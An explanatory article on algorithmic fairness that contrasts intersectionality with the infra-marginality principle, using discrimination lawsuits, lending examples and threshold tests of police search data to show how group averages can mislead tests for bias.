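# Intersectionality and infra-marginality in algorithmic fairness: which groups to protect, and whether their outcomes should be equal

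## What do intersectionality and infra-marginality mean?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decision systems, such as software that helps banks approve loans or courts assess defendants, should treat people of different races, sexes and other social groups. Two ideas from outside computer science underlie one of its lasting disputes. Intersectionality, which comes from legal scholarship and Black feminism, is the thesis that systems such as racism and sexism interlock, so that people subject to more than one of them face disadvantages that no single category describes. Infra-marginality comes from the statistics of discrimination, where it first referred to a measurement problem in which a group's average outcome can mislead an observer about the standard a decision-maker applied to that group. Computer scientists later attached a principle of fairness to each term, and the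 two principles lead to opposite recommendations when groups differ in measured risk.

### Intersectionality

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which examines three lawsuits that Black women brought under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work. In the best known, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women sued over layoffs at the company's St. Louis assembly plant, where the last workers hired were the first laid off. They argued that this seniority rule perpetuated the effects of the company's earlier refusal to hire Black women.

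According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), General Motors' St. Louis plant employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. It hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973, bringing the total to 155. After a recession began, the company cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378 in January 1974, laying off workers hired after May 24, 1968. Every Black woman at the plant except the janitor lost her job.

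The women had already lost in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976). The judge reasoned that General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act, so there was no past sex discrimination for its seniority system to perpetuate. Those women were white, and some worked in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery and had no Black women. The judge considered the race claim viable but wanted to merge it with another race suit against the company. The plaintiffs objected that their claim was not purely about race. The court would hear a case of "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both."

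So the court considered only whether the plant employed women when it assessed sex discrimination, and the race suit the judge had in mind would have ignored that the plaintiffs were women. Neither approach addressed the fact at the centre of the complaint, that the plant had kept out Black women in particular. Crenshaw concluded that courts reasoning this way protected Black women only to the extent that their experience coincided with that of white women or of Black men.

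The judge said he refused because he feared new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination." The worry has some basis. Two sexes and five racial categories make ten subgroups, and adding three age bands makes thirty, so anyone who wants to protect combinations has to say where to stop.

*DeGraffenreid* is a poor guide to US law as a whole, then or since. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit declined to adopt all of the lower court's reasoning; it upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back. Crenshaw pointed out that other courts had held that Title VII does protect Black women. She was interested in the habit of thought, and her second case shows the same habit causing a different injury. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, a Black woman complained that her employer had passed her over for promotion.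 The court would not let her represent all women, because she had complained only "as a Black female". She therefore could not use the company's figures on women in general, which showed a large gap, and had to prove her case from Black women's numbers alone. There were so few Black women that promoting two of them would have brought the group up to its expected share of supervisors, and the court did not consider this sufficient evidence of discrimination. Computer scientists would later face the same difficulty of drawing statistical conclusions about small subgroups.

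One court had thus treated Black women as too similar to other women to have a claim of their own, while another had treated them as too different to represent other women. Crenshaw attributed both rulings to what she called a single-axis framework, in which discrimination is considered along one category at a time. She challenged it with the image that gave intersectionality its name, a road crossing where traffic comes from several directions and an injured person may have been hit by one car or by several. A Black woman may suffer discrimination much as white women do, much as Black men do, or in both ways at once. Sometimes, Crenshaw argued, she suffers it specifically as a Black woman, in a form that adding racism to sexism would not predict.

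The article's wider criticism of discrimination law is the part most relevant to the dispute over algorithms. Crenshaw wrote that courts treat discrimination as the intrusion of race or sex into a decision that would otherwise be fair or neutral. They ask whether the plaintiff would have done better "but for" her race or her sex. That question does not address the conditions under which people arrive at the decision, and it best serves those who have only one disadvantage to remove. In the General Motors layoffs, for example, the rule of last hired, first fired mentioned neither race nor sex, and a manager could apply it without ill will toward anyone. It still passed on the effect of the years in which the plant hired almost no Black women. Scholars call this structural oppression, meaning lasting disadvantage of a group that institutions and social practices produce, whether or not any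 individual intends it.

The idea of intersectionality is older than the word. Crenshaw cited Sojourner Truth, who had been enslaved and who told a women's rights conference in Ohio in 1851 that she had ploughed, planted and endured whipping, and asked "ain't I a woman?" Twelve years before Crenshaw's article, a group of Black feminist lesbians, the Combahee River Collective (1977), issued a statement committing its members to struggle against racial, sexual, heterosexual and class oppression together, because "the major systems of oppression are interlocking." The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins popularised the term in the 1990s. According to *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018), she and others gave the theory its general form, in which overlapping systems of oppression harm people at the intersection of any protected categories, including disability and social class.

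Crenshaw wrote about judges, feminist theory and antiracist politics, and did not propose a statistical rule. Almost thirty years later, computer scientists drew on her work to require that a predictive system give similar outcomes to every combination of groups.

### A lending decision

Suppose a bank uses software to decide on loans. The software estimates the probability that each applicant will default, based on their income, debts and credit history. This estimate is the risk score, s(x). *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) distinguishes it from the true risk, r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x), which is the actual probability of default (Y = 1) among people with the visible characteristics x. The score approximates the true risk, sometimes badly. The bank picks a threshold t and refuses everyone whose score is t or higher. A protected attribute is a characteristic,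 such as race or sex, for which a law or fairness rule forbids unjustified differences in treatment or outcome.

Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people apply, that the scores are right, and that the bank sets its threshold at 20%. (The figures are invented.)

| Risk of default | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 200 | approve |
| 15% | 200 | 300 | approve |
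| 35% | 200 | 500 | refuse |

A group's risk distribution is the spread of scores within it. Its base rate is the share of the group that would default if everyone in it got a loan, which is 13% for group A and 23% for group B.

Calibration means that a score implies the same risk in every group. Of the people the software scores at 15%, 15% should default in each group, which here means 30 of 200 in group A and 45 of 300 in group B. Most people would want this property, but it guarantees rather little. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If people of different races in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to reject creditworthy minority applicants who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

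Parity concerns the decisions themselves and requires equal rates of a given outcome across groups. This bank is far from parity, since it approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* (Foulds and Pan, 2020) gives the two usual measures of the gap: the difference between the rates (here 30 percentage points) and their ratio (here 50/80, or 0.625). US employment guidelines use the ratio. Under their 80% rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice falls harder on one group even though the same rules apply to everyone. If the rule applied to loans, the bank's ratio would count as such evidence, but it would not by itself establish that the disparity was unlawful. As Corbett-Davies and Goel note, US law on adverse impact forbids unjustified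 disparities, and an employer may defend a requirement that the job really needs.

The ratio can also illustrate Crenshaw's point. Suppose a different bank receives 100 applications each from white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and approves 60 from each of the first three subgroups but 40 from Black women. The approval rate is 50% for women and 60% for men, and likewise 50% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants. Both ratios are about 0.83, so the bank would pass separate four-fifths checks on sex and race, even though it approves Black women at two-thirds the rate of each other subgroup.

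### The two senses of infra-marginality

In economics, the marginal case is the one at the edge of a decision. For the first bank, it would be an applicant whose risk is exactly 20%, whom a slightly stricter rule would exclude. Applicants with a 5% risk are infra-marginal because they are far from that edge and would get loans under almost any rule. Group A has three times as many of them as group B.

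The bank applies the same 20% threshold to everyone, but among the people it approves, 7.5% of group A default (60 of 800), compared with 11% of group B (55 of 500). The averages differ because of people far from the threshold. An investigator who saw only these default rates might wrongly conclude that the bank had been more lenient with group B, lending to people it would have refused in group A. An investigator who saw only the approval rates might wrongly conclude the reverse.

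The law professor Ian Ayres (2002), in *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices*, described this difficulty for police searches. If searches of minority drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, the police may be applying a lower threshold of evidence to minority drivers, but the lower success rate does not prove this because it is an average over all searches. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, credit Ayres with the first detailed discussion, though they find signs that researchers knew of the issue in 1993. They propose a remedy, the threshold test, which estimates the thresholds directly. Infra-marginality in this first sense is a fact about averages, and does not establish whether one threshold for everyone is just or why the groups' risks differ.

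The second sense came from critics. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) describes a "principle of infra-marginality", on which judgments of whether a decision is biased should take into account differences between groups in the distribution of merit or risk. It says the principle assumes that society is a level playing field, so that group differences in the data are often legitimate. *Differential Fairness* (Islam, Keya and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, acknowledges that the word "refers to a technical point" and explains that the group also uses it for the viewpoint they find behind the argument, which favours meritocracy over parity. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) calls those values politically conservative and holds that both Ayres and Simoiu and colleagues tacitly assume the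 disparities are fair.

The name is useful for a position that some people hold, but it overstates what these authors believe, since any of them could accept the statistics and reject the label. Ayres raised the problem as one limitation of outcome tests, but he defended the tests and concluded that they can provide credible evidence of racial profiling. Simoiu and colleagues define discrimination as the use of different thresholds, which is close to the principle, but nothing they argue requires a level playing field. One of their explanations for differing risk distributions is that innocent people who expect discrimination may behave nervously and so look guilty. Corbett-Davies and Goel come closest to the position, since they argue that it is often preferable to treat similarly risky people similarly. But they also write that single thresholds "do not work in all circumstances", and they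 allow that a bank that held some groups to a different standard might, over time, spread wealth more evenly.

*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) uses the term in a third way, which can confuse readers. It measures infra-marginality as the extent to which a classifier's decisions depart from those of a single threshold on true risk. The first bank scores zero, the best possible score, although its averages show the problem that Ayres described.

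The two principles disagree about the first bank. Under the infra-marginality principle, it has done nothing wrong, because it applied the same risk threshold to everyone. To reach parity without refusing more of group A, it would have to lend to 300 people in group B whose risk is 35% while refusing 200 people in group A with the same risk. Satisfying the 80% rule alone would take 140 such loans. A defender of the single threshold would call that a double standard. An intersectional critic would ask how group B came to have a base rate of 23%. If structural oppression lowered its members' incomes and damaged their credit, a rule that takes their risk as given carries that harm into new lending decisions. Foulds and colleagues want such differences "rectified, rather than codified", and they infer that parity is typically desirable, assuming that potential does not differ much between groups.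 When risk differs between groups, the infra-marginality principle calls for equal thresholds and the intersectional view calls for equal outcomes, and this bank cannot provide both unless it approves or refuses every applicant.

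## How can group averages mislead a test for discrimination?

An investigator who suspects a bank or a police force of discrimination rarely sees the threshold its staff apply. Police records, for example, typically show how often officers searched drivers of each race and how often they found something. The investigator has to infer the threshold from these averages. The two most common methods can both give wrong answers, and occasionally they make the favoured group look like the victim.

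### The benchmark test and the outcome test

A benchmark test compares decision rates. If a bank approves white applicants more often than minority applicants, the gap may reflect bias, or the minority applicants may have been less creditworthy on average. Investigators try to separate the two by comparing people with the same income, savings and credit score, but decision-makers also act on much that isn't recorded. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of evasiveness. If evasive people are more likely to carry contraband, and one group contains more of them, police officers may search that group more often even when they apply the same standard to everyone. A researcher whose records omit evasiveness will mistake the gap for bias.

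Controlling for more variables can hide discrimination. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, imagine officers who search on weaker evidence in neighbourhoods with many minority residents but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. An analyst who compares only people from the same neighbourhood will find no discrimination.

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking instead at how decisions turn out. Suppose minority applicants are less creditworthy on average. An unprejudiced lender would refuse more of them, but Becker argued that those it accepted should repay as often as the white applicants it accepted. If they repay more often, the lender has apparently been accepting only exceptionally good minority applicants. This outcome test is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what the loan officer knew. For the police searches that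 Ayres discussed, the warning sign is instead a low hit rate, which is the share of searches that succeed.

Becker's reasoning is sound for people right at the threshold, but the test averages over everyone above it, which creates the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu and colleagues give an example in which white drivers come in two easily distinguishable types, with a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband. Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time, so the outcome test indicates discrimination against Black drivers, although everyone faced the same rule. The hit rates here are almost no evidence of which rule officers used, because no driver's chance lies between 1% and 50%. Officers could set the threshold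 at 5% for one race and 40% for the other without changing either hit rate.

Economists have tried to defend the outcome test by restricting where it applies. Knowles, Persico and Todd argued in 2001 that if drivers weigh the risk of a search before carrying contraband, and officers weigh the burden of searching, behaviour settles at a point where the hit rate equals the threshold. Critics replied that this requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is. Other researchers estimate outcomes at the margin directly, using the near-random assignment of cases to decision-makers. Gaebler and Goel consider that approach statistically compelling, but it works only where cases are assigned this way and records show who decided each one.

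### Two explanations for the same figures

Agreement between the two tests doesn't show that they are right. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two cases in which the tests agree with each other, but in one of them both tests are wrong.

In their model, an officer looks at a stopped driver and uses everything visible to estimate the probability p that the driver has contraband. The officer searches if p reaches the threshold for that driver's group. A group's search rate is the share of its stopped drivers whose p reaches the threshold, and its hit rate is the average p among those drivers.

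The risk distributions in the example are beta distributions, which range from 0 to 1 and have two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β means the group's risks are clustered more closely around that mean.

| Case | Drivers | Threshold | Search rate | Hit rate | α | β | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 30% | 71% | 39% | 10.2 | 18.8 | 35% |
| A | Blue | 35% | 64% | 44% | 10.3 | 16.2 | 39% |
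| B | Red | 30% | 71% | 39% | 10.8 | 19.8 | 35% |
| B | Blue | 25% | 64% | 44% | 2.1 | 4.1 | 34% |

In both cases, police search red drivers more often than blue drivers, and those searches find contraband less often, so both tests indicate discrimination against red drivers. This is correct in case A but wrong in case B, where blue drivers face the lower threshold and are the ones discriminated against.

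The difference lies in the spread of risk, which is wider for blue drivers in case B because their α + β is only 6.2, against 30.6 for red drivers. Many blue drivers are plainly low-risk, which keeps their search rate down even under a stricter regime, and others are plainly high-risk, which pushes their hit rate up. Simoiu and colleagues point out that groups can differ in this way for ordinary reasons. For example, one group might be better at hiding things, so that officers find it harder to tell the innocent from the guilty. An investigator with only the four search and hit rates cannot distinguish case A from case B, however many stops the records contain.

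### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues therefore built a model that estimates the thresholds and the risk distributions together. It assumes that each stop happens in three steps.

1. The officer observes a probability p, which the model draws from a beta distribution for drivers of race r stopped by department d. That distribution has mean φ and total count λ (the α + β above).
2. The officer searches if p is at least t, the threshold that department d applies to race r.
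3. If there is a search, it turns up contraband with probability p.

The value of p reflects everything an officer might notice, such as nervousness or the smell of marijuana, so researchers do not need a record of these details. This avoids the main weakness of the benchmark test.

Without restrictions, the model would have more unknowns than observations, because each combination of race and department has three unknowns (φ, λ and t) but only two observations, a search rate and a hit rate. With 4 racial groups and 100 departments, that is 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations, and cases A and B show what can happen when the unknowns are free. The model therefore restricts the risk distributions. It builds the mean from one term for race and one for the department, φ = logit⁻¹(φ_r + φ_d), where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, and it builds the total count in the same way, λ = exp(λ_r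 + λ_d). Fixing the department terms at zero for the largest department leaves 206 parameters for all the risk distributions. Adding the 400 thresholds makes 606, fewer than the 800 observations.

The model assumes that risk may differ by race and by department, but that the gap between two races is the same in every department on the log-odds scale. Thresholds may vary freely across combinations of race and department. Fitting the model to all the departments at once gives the thresholds that best account for the overall pattern. Its hierarchical Bayesian structure pulls estimates for departments with few stops towards the statewide average.

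### Searches in North Carolina

The data came from 4.5 million traffic stops that the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina made between 2009 and 2014. Officers searched 4.1% of the drivers they stopped, and 29% of the searches found contraband.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
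| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

Officers apparently searched Black and Hispanic drivers on about half the evidence they required for white drivers. The estimated search thresholds for both groups were lower than for white drivers in nearly every department. The results of the two simpler tests were less clear. Both tests indicated discrimination against Black drivers in 57 departments and against white drivers in one, but they contradicted each other in 42. The outcome test indicated discrimination against Asian drivers because their hit rate was below that of white drivers, but the estimated thresholds for the two groups were close.

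Raleigh is the clearest case of the outcome test giving a misleading result. Police there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers. Hit rates alone would suggest discrimination against white drivers. The model instead estimated that the chance of finding contraband at which police would search was 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests discrimination against Black drivers. It produced these estimates because it inferred that the share of drivers with a risk above 20% was about four times as large among Black drivers. A plausible reason is that stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search because an officer had observed suspected contraband, and such searches succeed 52% of the time.

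Simoiu and colleagues concede that it is hard to know which test is right about Raleigh, but add that discrimination against white drivers would conflict with earlier research on traffic stops. That conflict is a fair reason for suspicion, but not evidence about Raleigh. The plain-view searches are better support because they come from the city's own records.

In these results, correcting for infra-marginality strengthened the case that police discriminated against minorities. This matters to the wider dispute because critics sometimes see arguments about infra-marginality as a way to excuse unequal outcomes.

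Simoiu and colleagues checked the 15% and 7% estimates by repeating the analysis separately by year, time of day, age and gender. The thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers were lower every time. As a placebo test, they replaced race with the day of the week, and then with the season, and found only small differences. Because the law allows some searches on weaker evidence, such as searches of people on probation, they also repeated the analysis using only searches for probable cause and removing those likely to involve probation. The estimates became 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. A stricter legal standard should raise the thresholds, but the jump from 15% to 40% for white drivers suggests that the ordering of the groups is much more trustworthy than any single figure.

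Police may have had non-discriminatory reasons to search minority drivers on less evidence. The records do not show what officers suspected, and if they suspected more serious crimes when they stopped minority drivers, a lower threshold for searching might have been reasonable. Searches may also take the police less time in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, by Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues, provides some national evidence on marijuana. It found that legalisation reduced searches of white, Black and Hispanic drivers, but a gap in search thresholds persisted.

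### Faster versions and new uses

The original model could take hours to fit, which discouraged the dozens of reruns that checks like these require. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel replaced the beta distributions with what they call discriminant distributions. They assume that the signals from innocent and guilty people each follow a bell curve, with the guilty curve shifted upwards, and that the officer converts the signal into a probability of guilt. They can then describe a group with two numbers, the share who are guilty and the distance between the curves. Search and hit rates can be calculated using normal distributions, and the fitting time on their data fell from 5,977 seconds to 42.

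They used the faster test on 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York City between 2008 and 2012, and found that officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians at lower thresholds than white pedestrians in the same precinct. Thresholds from the new and old models had a correlation of 0.95, which is some evidence that the result did not depend on the choice of curve.

Pierson and colleagues also examined the decision to stop someone, using about 723,000 stops for suspected weapon possession. These decisions are harder to study because police do not record the people they walk past. The researchers assumed that officers were equally likely to encounter anyone living in a precinct and took its racial make-up from the census. They then varied the white share from half to double the census figure. The estimated threshold stayed between 5.7% and 6.1% for white pedestrians, 1.8% and 2.1% for Hispanic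 pedestrians, and 0.8% and 1.2% for Black pedestrians.

The same statistics apply to medical testing, where a high threshold harms patients by denying them tests. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US health officials watched the share of tests that came back positive, and a high share among Black patients suggested that doctors were testing them too little. Pierson (2020), in *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests*, pointed out that this comparison is an outcome test and has the usual flaw. If 50% of white patients with symptoms and 75% of Black patients with symptoms have the disease, and clinics test everyone with symptoms, the positive rates differ although the rule is the same. She adapted the threshold test to county data from Indiana and found that minorities generally did face higher thresholds. The data were poor, since officials in the median county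 had recorded ethnicity for only about half of cases and tests, but the finding held under three ways of handling the gaps.

A more recent result raises doubts about the threshold test. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, adapted the "veil of darkness" test, which compares police stops before and after nightfall on the assumption that officers find it harder to see race in the dark. They fitted the threshold test separately to daylight and nighttime stops in New York, using only hours that are light in some months and dark in others. A group's risk of carrying contraband should not change abruptly at sunset, but the estimated risk distributions differed sharply between daylight and darkness. The test had evidently not fully separated differences in risk from differences in the search threshold.

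To fix this, Yuan and Ye require each race's risk distribution to be the same in daylight and darkness, and thresholds to be no higher in darkness than in daylight. In simulations, their version detected more of the precincts with built-in bias, although the original test estimated the thresholds with a smaller average error. On the real data, both versions indicated that police favoured white pedestrians. The shared risk distribution is a sensible constraint, but the rule about darkness is harder to defend. Yuan and Ye argue that if thresholds are lower at night, they are also closer together, but thresholds of 50% and 48% by day could fall to 45% and 24% at night, which would widen the gap.

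### Combining the two simple tests

Goel, who helped create the threshold test, later wrote with Gaebler that it is "sensitive to the exact model form" and that the data alone do not identify its estimates. Their alternative needs no model fitting. It indicates discrimination against a group only when the benchmark test and the outcome test agree. For police searches, this means that officers search the group more often but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. If the tests disagree, the result is inconclusive.

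Cases A and B showed that agreement can mislead, so the method needs a condition on the risk distributions. Statisticians call this condition the monotone likelihood ratio property. It holds if one group's share of the people at each level of risk only rises, or only falls, as risk increases. In symbols, Pr(G = 1 | R = r) must be a monotonic function of r, where G marks the group and R is the risk.

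Gaebler and Goel prove that, under this condition, at least one of the two simple tests must be right. The condition implies that, at any common threshold, the group with the higher base rate has at least as large a share of its members above it, and that those members have at least as high an average risk. Suppose police search red drivers more often than blue drivers but find contraband on them less often, and suppose red drivers do not face a lower threshold. If red drivers had the lower base rate, police could not be searching them more often. If they had the higher base rate, searches of them could not be succeeding less often. Both cases contradict the search data, so red drivers must face the lower threshold.

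Gaebler and Goel's *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* gives an exact version of the condition for beta distributions, which is that one group must have an α at least as large as the other's and a β no larger. Case A satisfies it, since blue drivers have the larger α (10.3 against 10.2) and the smaller β (16.2 against 18.8). Case B does not, since red drivers have both the larger α and the larger β. In Case B, blue drivers are over-represented at both the bottom and the top of the risk scale. Because the combined test uses only the rates that the two cases share, it finds discrimination against red drivers in both, correctly in A and wrongly in B.

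The method can also indicate discrimination where there is none. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024), an earlier version of the article, describes a lender that requires every applicant to have at least a 50% chance of repaying. It lends to 50% of red applicants and 38% of blue applicants. Among the borrowers, 62% of the red group and 67% of the blue group repay. Both simple tests indicate discrimination against blue applicants, but the cause is again a wider spread of risk in the blue group.

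The combined test therefore depends on decision-makers being able to tell high risk from low risk about equally well in each group. Gaebler and Goel examined data on online lending, bail, police searches of pedestrians and law school admissions, and found that this condition held approximately in all four. This evidence is encouraging but not decisive, because their risk estimates rest on incomplete records. For example, they could see repayment only for people who got loans. They then used the estimated risk distributions to simulate decisions under many pairs of thresholds. When the combined test indicated discrimination, it almost always identified the correct group as disadvantaged, whereas the ordinary outcome test often identified the group that the simulated decision-makers had favoured. The combined test's main weakness was that it missed moderate double standards where base rates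 differed greatly, as in law school admissions.

Gaebler and Goel applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have implied that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than they did Black people. Gaebler and Goel could not check whether their condition held in the California data, because officers record many details only when they conduct a search. They rely on its having held approximately in the New York data.

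An inconclusive result does not rule out discrimination. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) applied the combined test to peer review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes both rejected and accepted submissions. Among 10,416 borderline papers, those with no author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than other papers with the same reviewer scores. If the conference had held these papers to a higher standard, they should have later done better on citations and similar measures. The researchers found no reliable sign of this across 27 comparisons.

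Yet the gap was 3.4 points where an online preprint had revealed who the authors were, and only 0.2 points where none had. This may be because the people making the final decisions used the authors' institutions as a clue to quality, which economists call statistical discrimination. Ibrahim and colleagues note that outcome tests may not detect it, because an accurate clue leaves the papers at the margin equally good. The threshold test likewise won't flag an officer who treats race as evidence of guilt and then applies one threshold to the resulting probabilities, although US law generally forbids officers to use race in that way.

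### Where the risk distributions come from

All of these methods are designed to detect a double standard. They estimate or work around the risk distributions without explaining why they differ, and the institution being tested may be part of the reason. In the New York data, the white pedestrians whom police stopped were more likely to be carrying contraband than the Black and Hispanic pedestrians they stopped. Gaebler and Goel think this is probably because officers discriminated in deciding whom to stop. A police force could stop many innocent Black pedestrians on flimsy grounds, apply the same search threshold to everyone it stopped, and still pass a test of its searches.

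The distributions also depend on what information decision-makers choose to collect. Gaebler and Goel suggest that where their condition fails, one might ask whether someone is ignoring useful facts to hide an intention to discriminate. Lenders did this through redlining, a real version of the earlier example in which a bank scored applicants by neighbourhood alone.

Other causes lie outside the decision. In the earlier lending example, a perfect test would return a threshold of 20% for both groups whether group B's higher default rate came from a recent factory closure or from decades in which employers refused to hire its members.

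## Why might fairness mean one risk threshold for everyone?

Looking for double standards makes sense if they are what makes a decision unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the fullest argument that they often are. They weigh a decision's harms and benefits, and conclude that when these are the same for everyone, the best rule is a single cut-off on an accurate estimate of risk. A longer 2023 version, written with Johann Gaebler, Hamed Nilforoshan and Ravi Shroff, keeps this conclusion but discusses the cases where it fails in more detail.

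### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the bank in the earlier example earns $1,000 on a loan that the customer repays and loses $4,000 on a loan that ends in default. Refusing an applicant earns nothing and costs nothing. If an applicant's risk of default is r, the bank's expected profit from lending is

1,000(1 − r) − 4,000r = 1,000 − 5,000r

The bank's expected profit is positive when r is below 20%, so it set its threshold there. It expects to make $750 on an applicant with a 5% risk and $250 at 15%, and to lose $750 at 35%.

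Corbett-Davies and Goel derive a general formula with four quantities. Applied to lending, b₀₀ is the benefit of approving someone who would repay, c₀₁ the cost of approving someone who would default, b₁₁ the benefit of refusing someone who would default, and c₁₀ the cost of refusing someone who would repay. Refusal is at least as good as approval when

r ≥ (b₀₀ + c₁₀) / (b₀₀ + b₁₁ + c₀₁ + c₁₀)

For this bank, b₁₁ and c₁₀ are zero, so the threshold is 1,000/5,000, or 20%. The formula doesn't refer to groups, so if the four quantities are the same for everyone, the threshold is too. A bank that used 10% for one group and 40% for another would turn away profitable customers in the first group and make unprofitable loans in the second.

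The formula also applies to decisions that aren't about profit. If treating diabetes early is worth 50 times the cost and trouble of a blood test, doctors should test anyone with at least a 2% chance of having the disease. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining a defendant does harm, courts should detain people whose chance of committing one is at least 50%. Someone has to decide what these things are worth, because risk scores don't measure that.

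Part of the argument holds even for people who want parity. Suppose a lender approves one applicant and refuses a lower-risk applicant from the same group. Swapping them would leave the group's approval rate unchanged and reduce expected defaults. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) uses a swap of this kind to prove that, under its assumptions, a lender bound by a fairness constraint can still do best with a threshold inside each group. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) proves that, for any given loan rate, such a threshold is best for the group as well as the lender. Neither proof shows whether two groups should have the same threshold. That part of the argument assumes that the stakes are equal.

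### Why equal thresholds give unequal rates

A group's approval rate depends on both the bank's decision rule and the group's risk distribution. Let d(r) be 1 if the bank approves people with risk r and 0 if it refuses them, and let f(r) be the share of the group with that risk. The approval rate is the sum of d(r) × f(r) over all levels of risk. The same rule d gives a rate of 0.6 + 0.2, or 80%, for group A and 0.2 + 0.3, or 50%, for group B.

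Error rates are averages over the same distributions, so they usually differ too. Among people who would have repaid, the bank refuses 15% in group A (130 of 870) and 42% in group B (325 of 770). Researchers call this the false positive rate, because the bank wrongly predicted default. The gap is probably the most troubling part of the example, since a creditworthy member of group B is nearly three times as likely to be refused. A defender of the single threshold would reply that the bank could not distinguish these people from applicants with the same 35% risk who would have defaulted, and that it also refused group A applicants with that risk.

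Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that false positive rates are a poor guide to how well a group is doing. They imagine prosecutors starting to pursue minor drug offences that mostly involve Black people. Courts release these low-risk defendants before trial, so the number of Black defendants who would not reoffend rises, while the number wrongly detained stays the same. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls, although the policy has arguably hurt Black people.

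Better data would help the bank find more of the creditworthy people in group B but would not produce parity. The mean of a group's risk distribution is its base rate, so two groups with different base rates have different distributions whichever variables the bank uses. With perfect foresight, the bank would make no errors in either group but would still approve 87% of group A and 77% of group B.

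The 2023 version proves that, for almost every set of continuous risk distributions, no rule that makes the best decision for each person achieves parity or equal false positive rates. Parity would require exactly the same share of each group to fall above the threshold, and a slight change in either group's distribution would make the shares unequal. However, the theorem covers only exact equality, and a requirement that tolerates some difference, such as the 80% rule, may still permit the best threshold.

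### What equal rates can cost

Diabetes screening is the most persuasive example, because the patient receives both the benefit and the cost of the test. In survey data on about 15,000 US adults, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. A rule of screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would cover 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans who needed a test would then miss it, and some white Americans would have a test that was not worth their while. As there is no shortage of tests, nobody would gain from this. (The original rates would pass the 80% rule, since 69 is 85% of 81.)

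The harm from parity is less clear in lending. The bank expects a profit of $725,000 under its single threshold, and parity would cost it at least $125,000 of that. One of the cheapest ways to reach parity is to approve 600 people from each group. The bank would then refuse 200 people in group A whose risk is 15% and approve 100 people in group B whose risk is 35%. The 200 would be worse off, but the bank's profit doesn't measure whether the 100 would be better off. About 35 of them would default, and Corbett-Davies and Goel note that defaulters face fees, penalties and trouble borrowing again. About 65 would repay, and some of those might use the loan to start a business or buy a home. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the best threshold for a bank may not be the best for society, so their claim that parity can harm every group is much better supported for screening than for lending.

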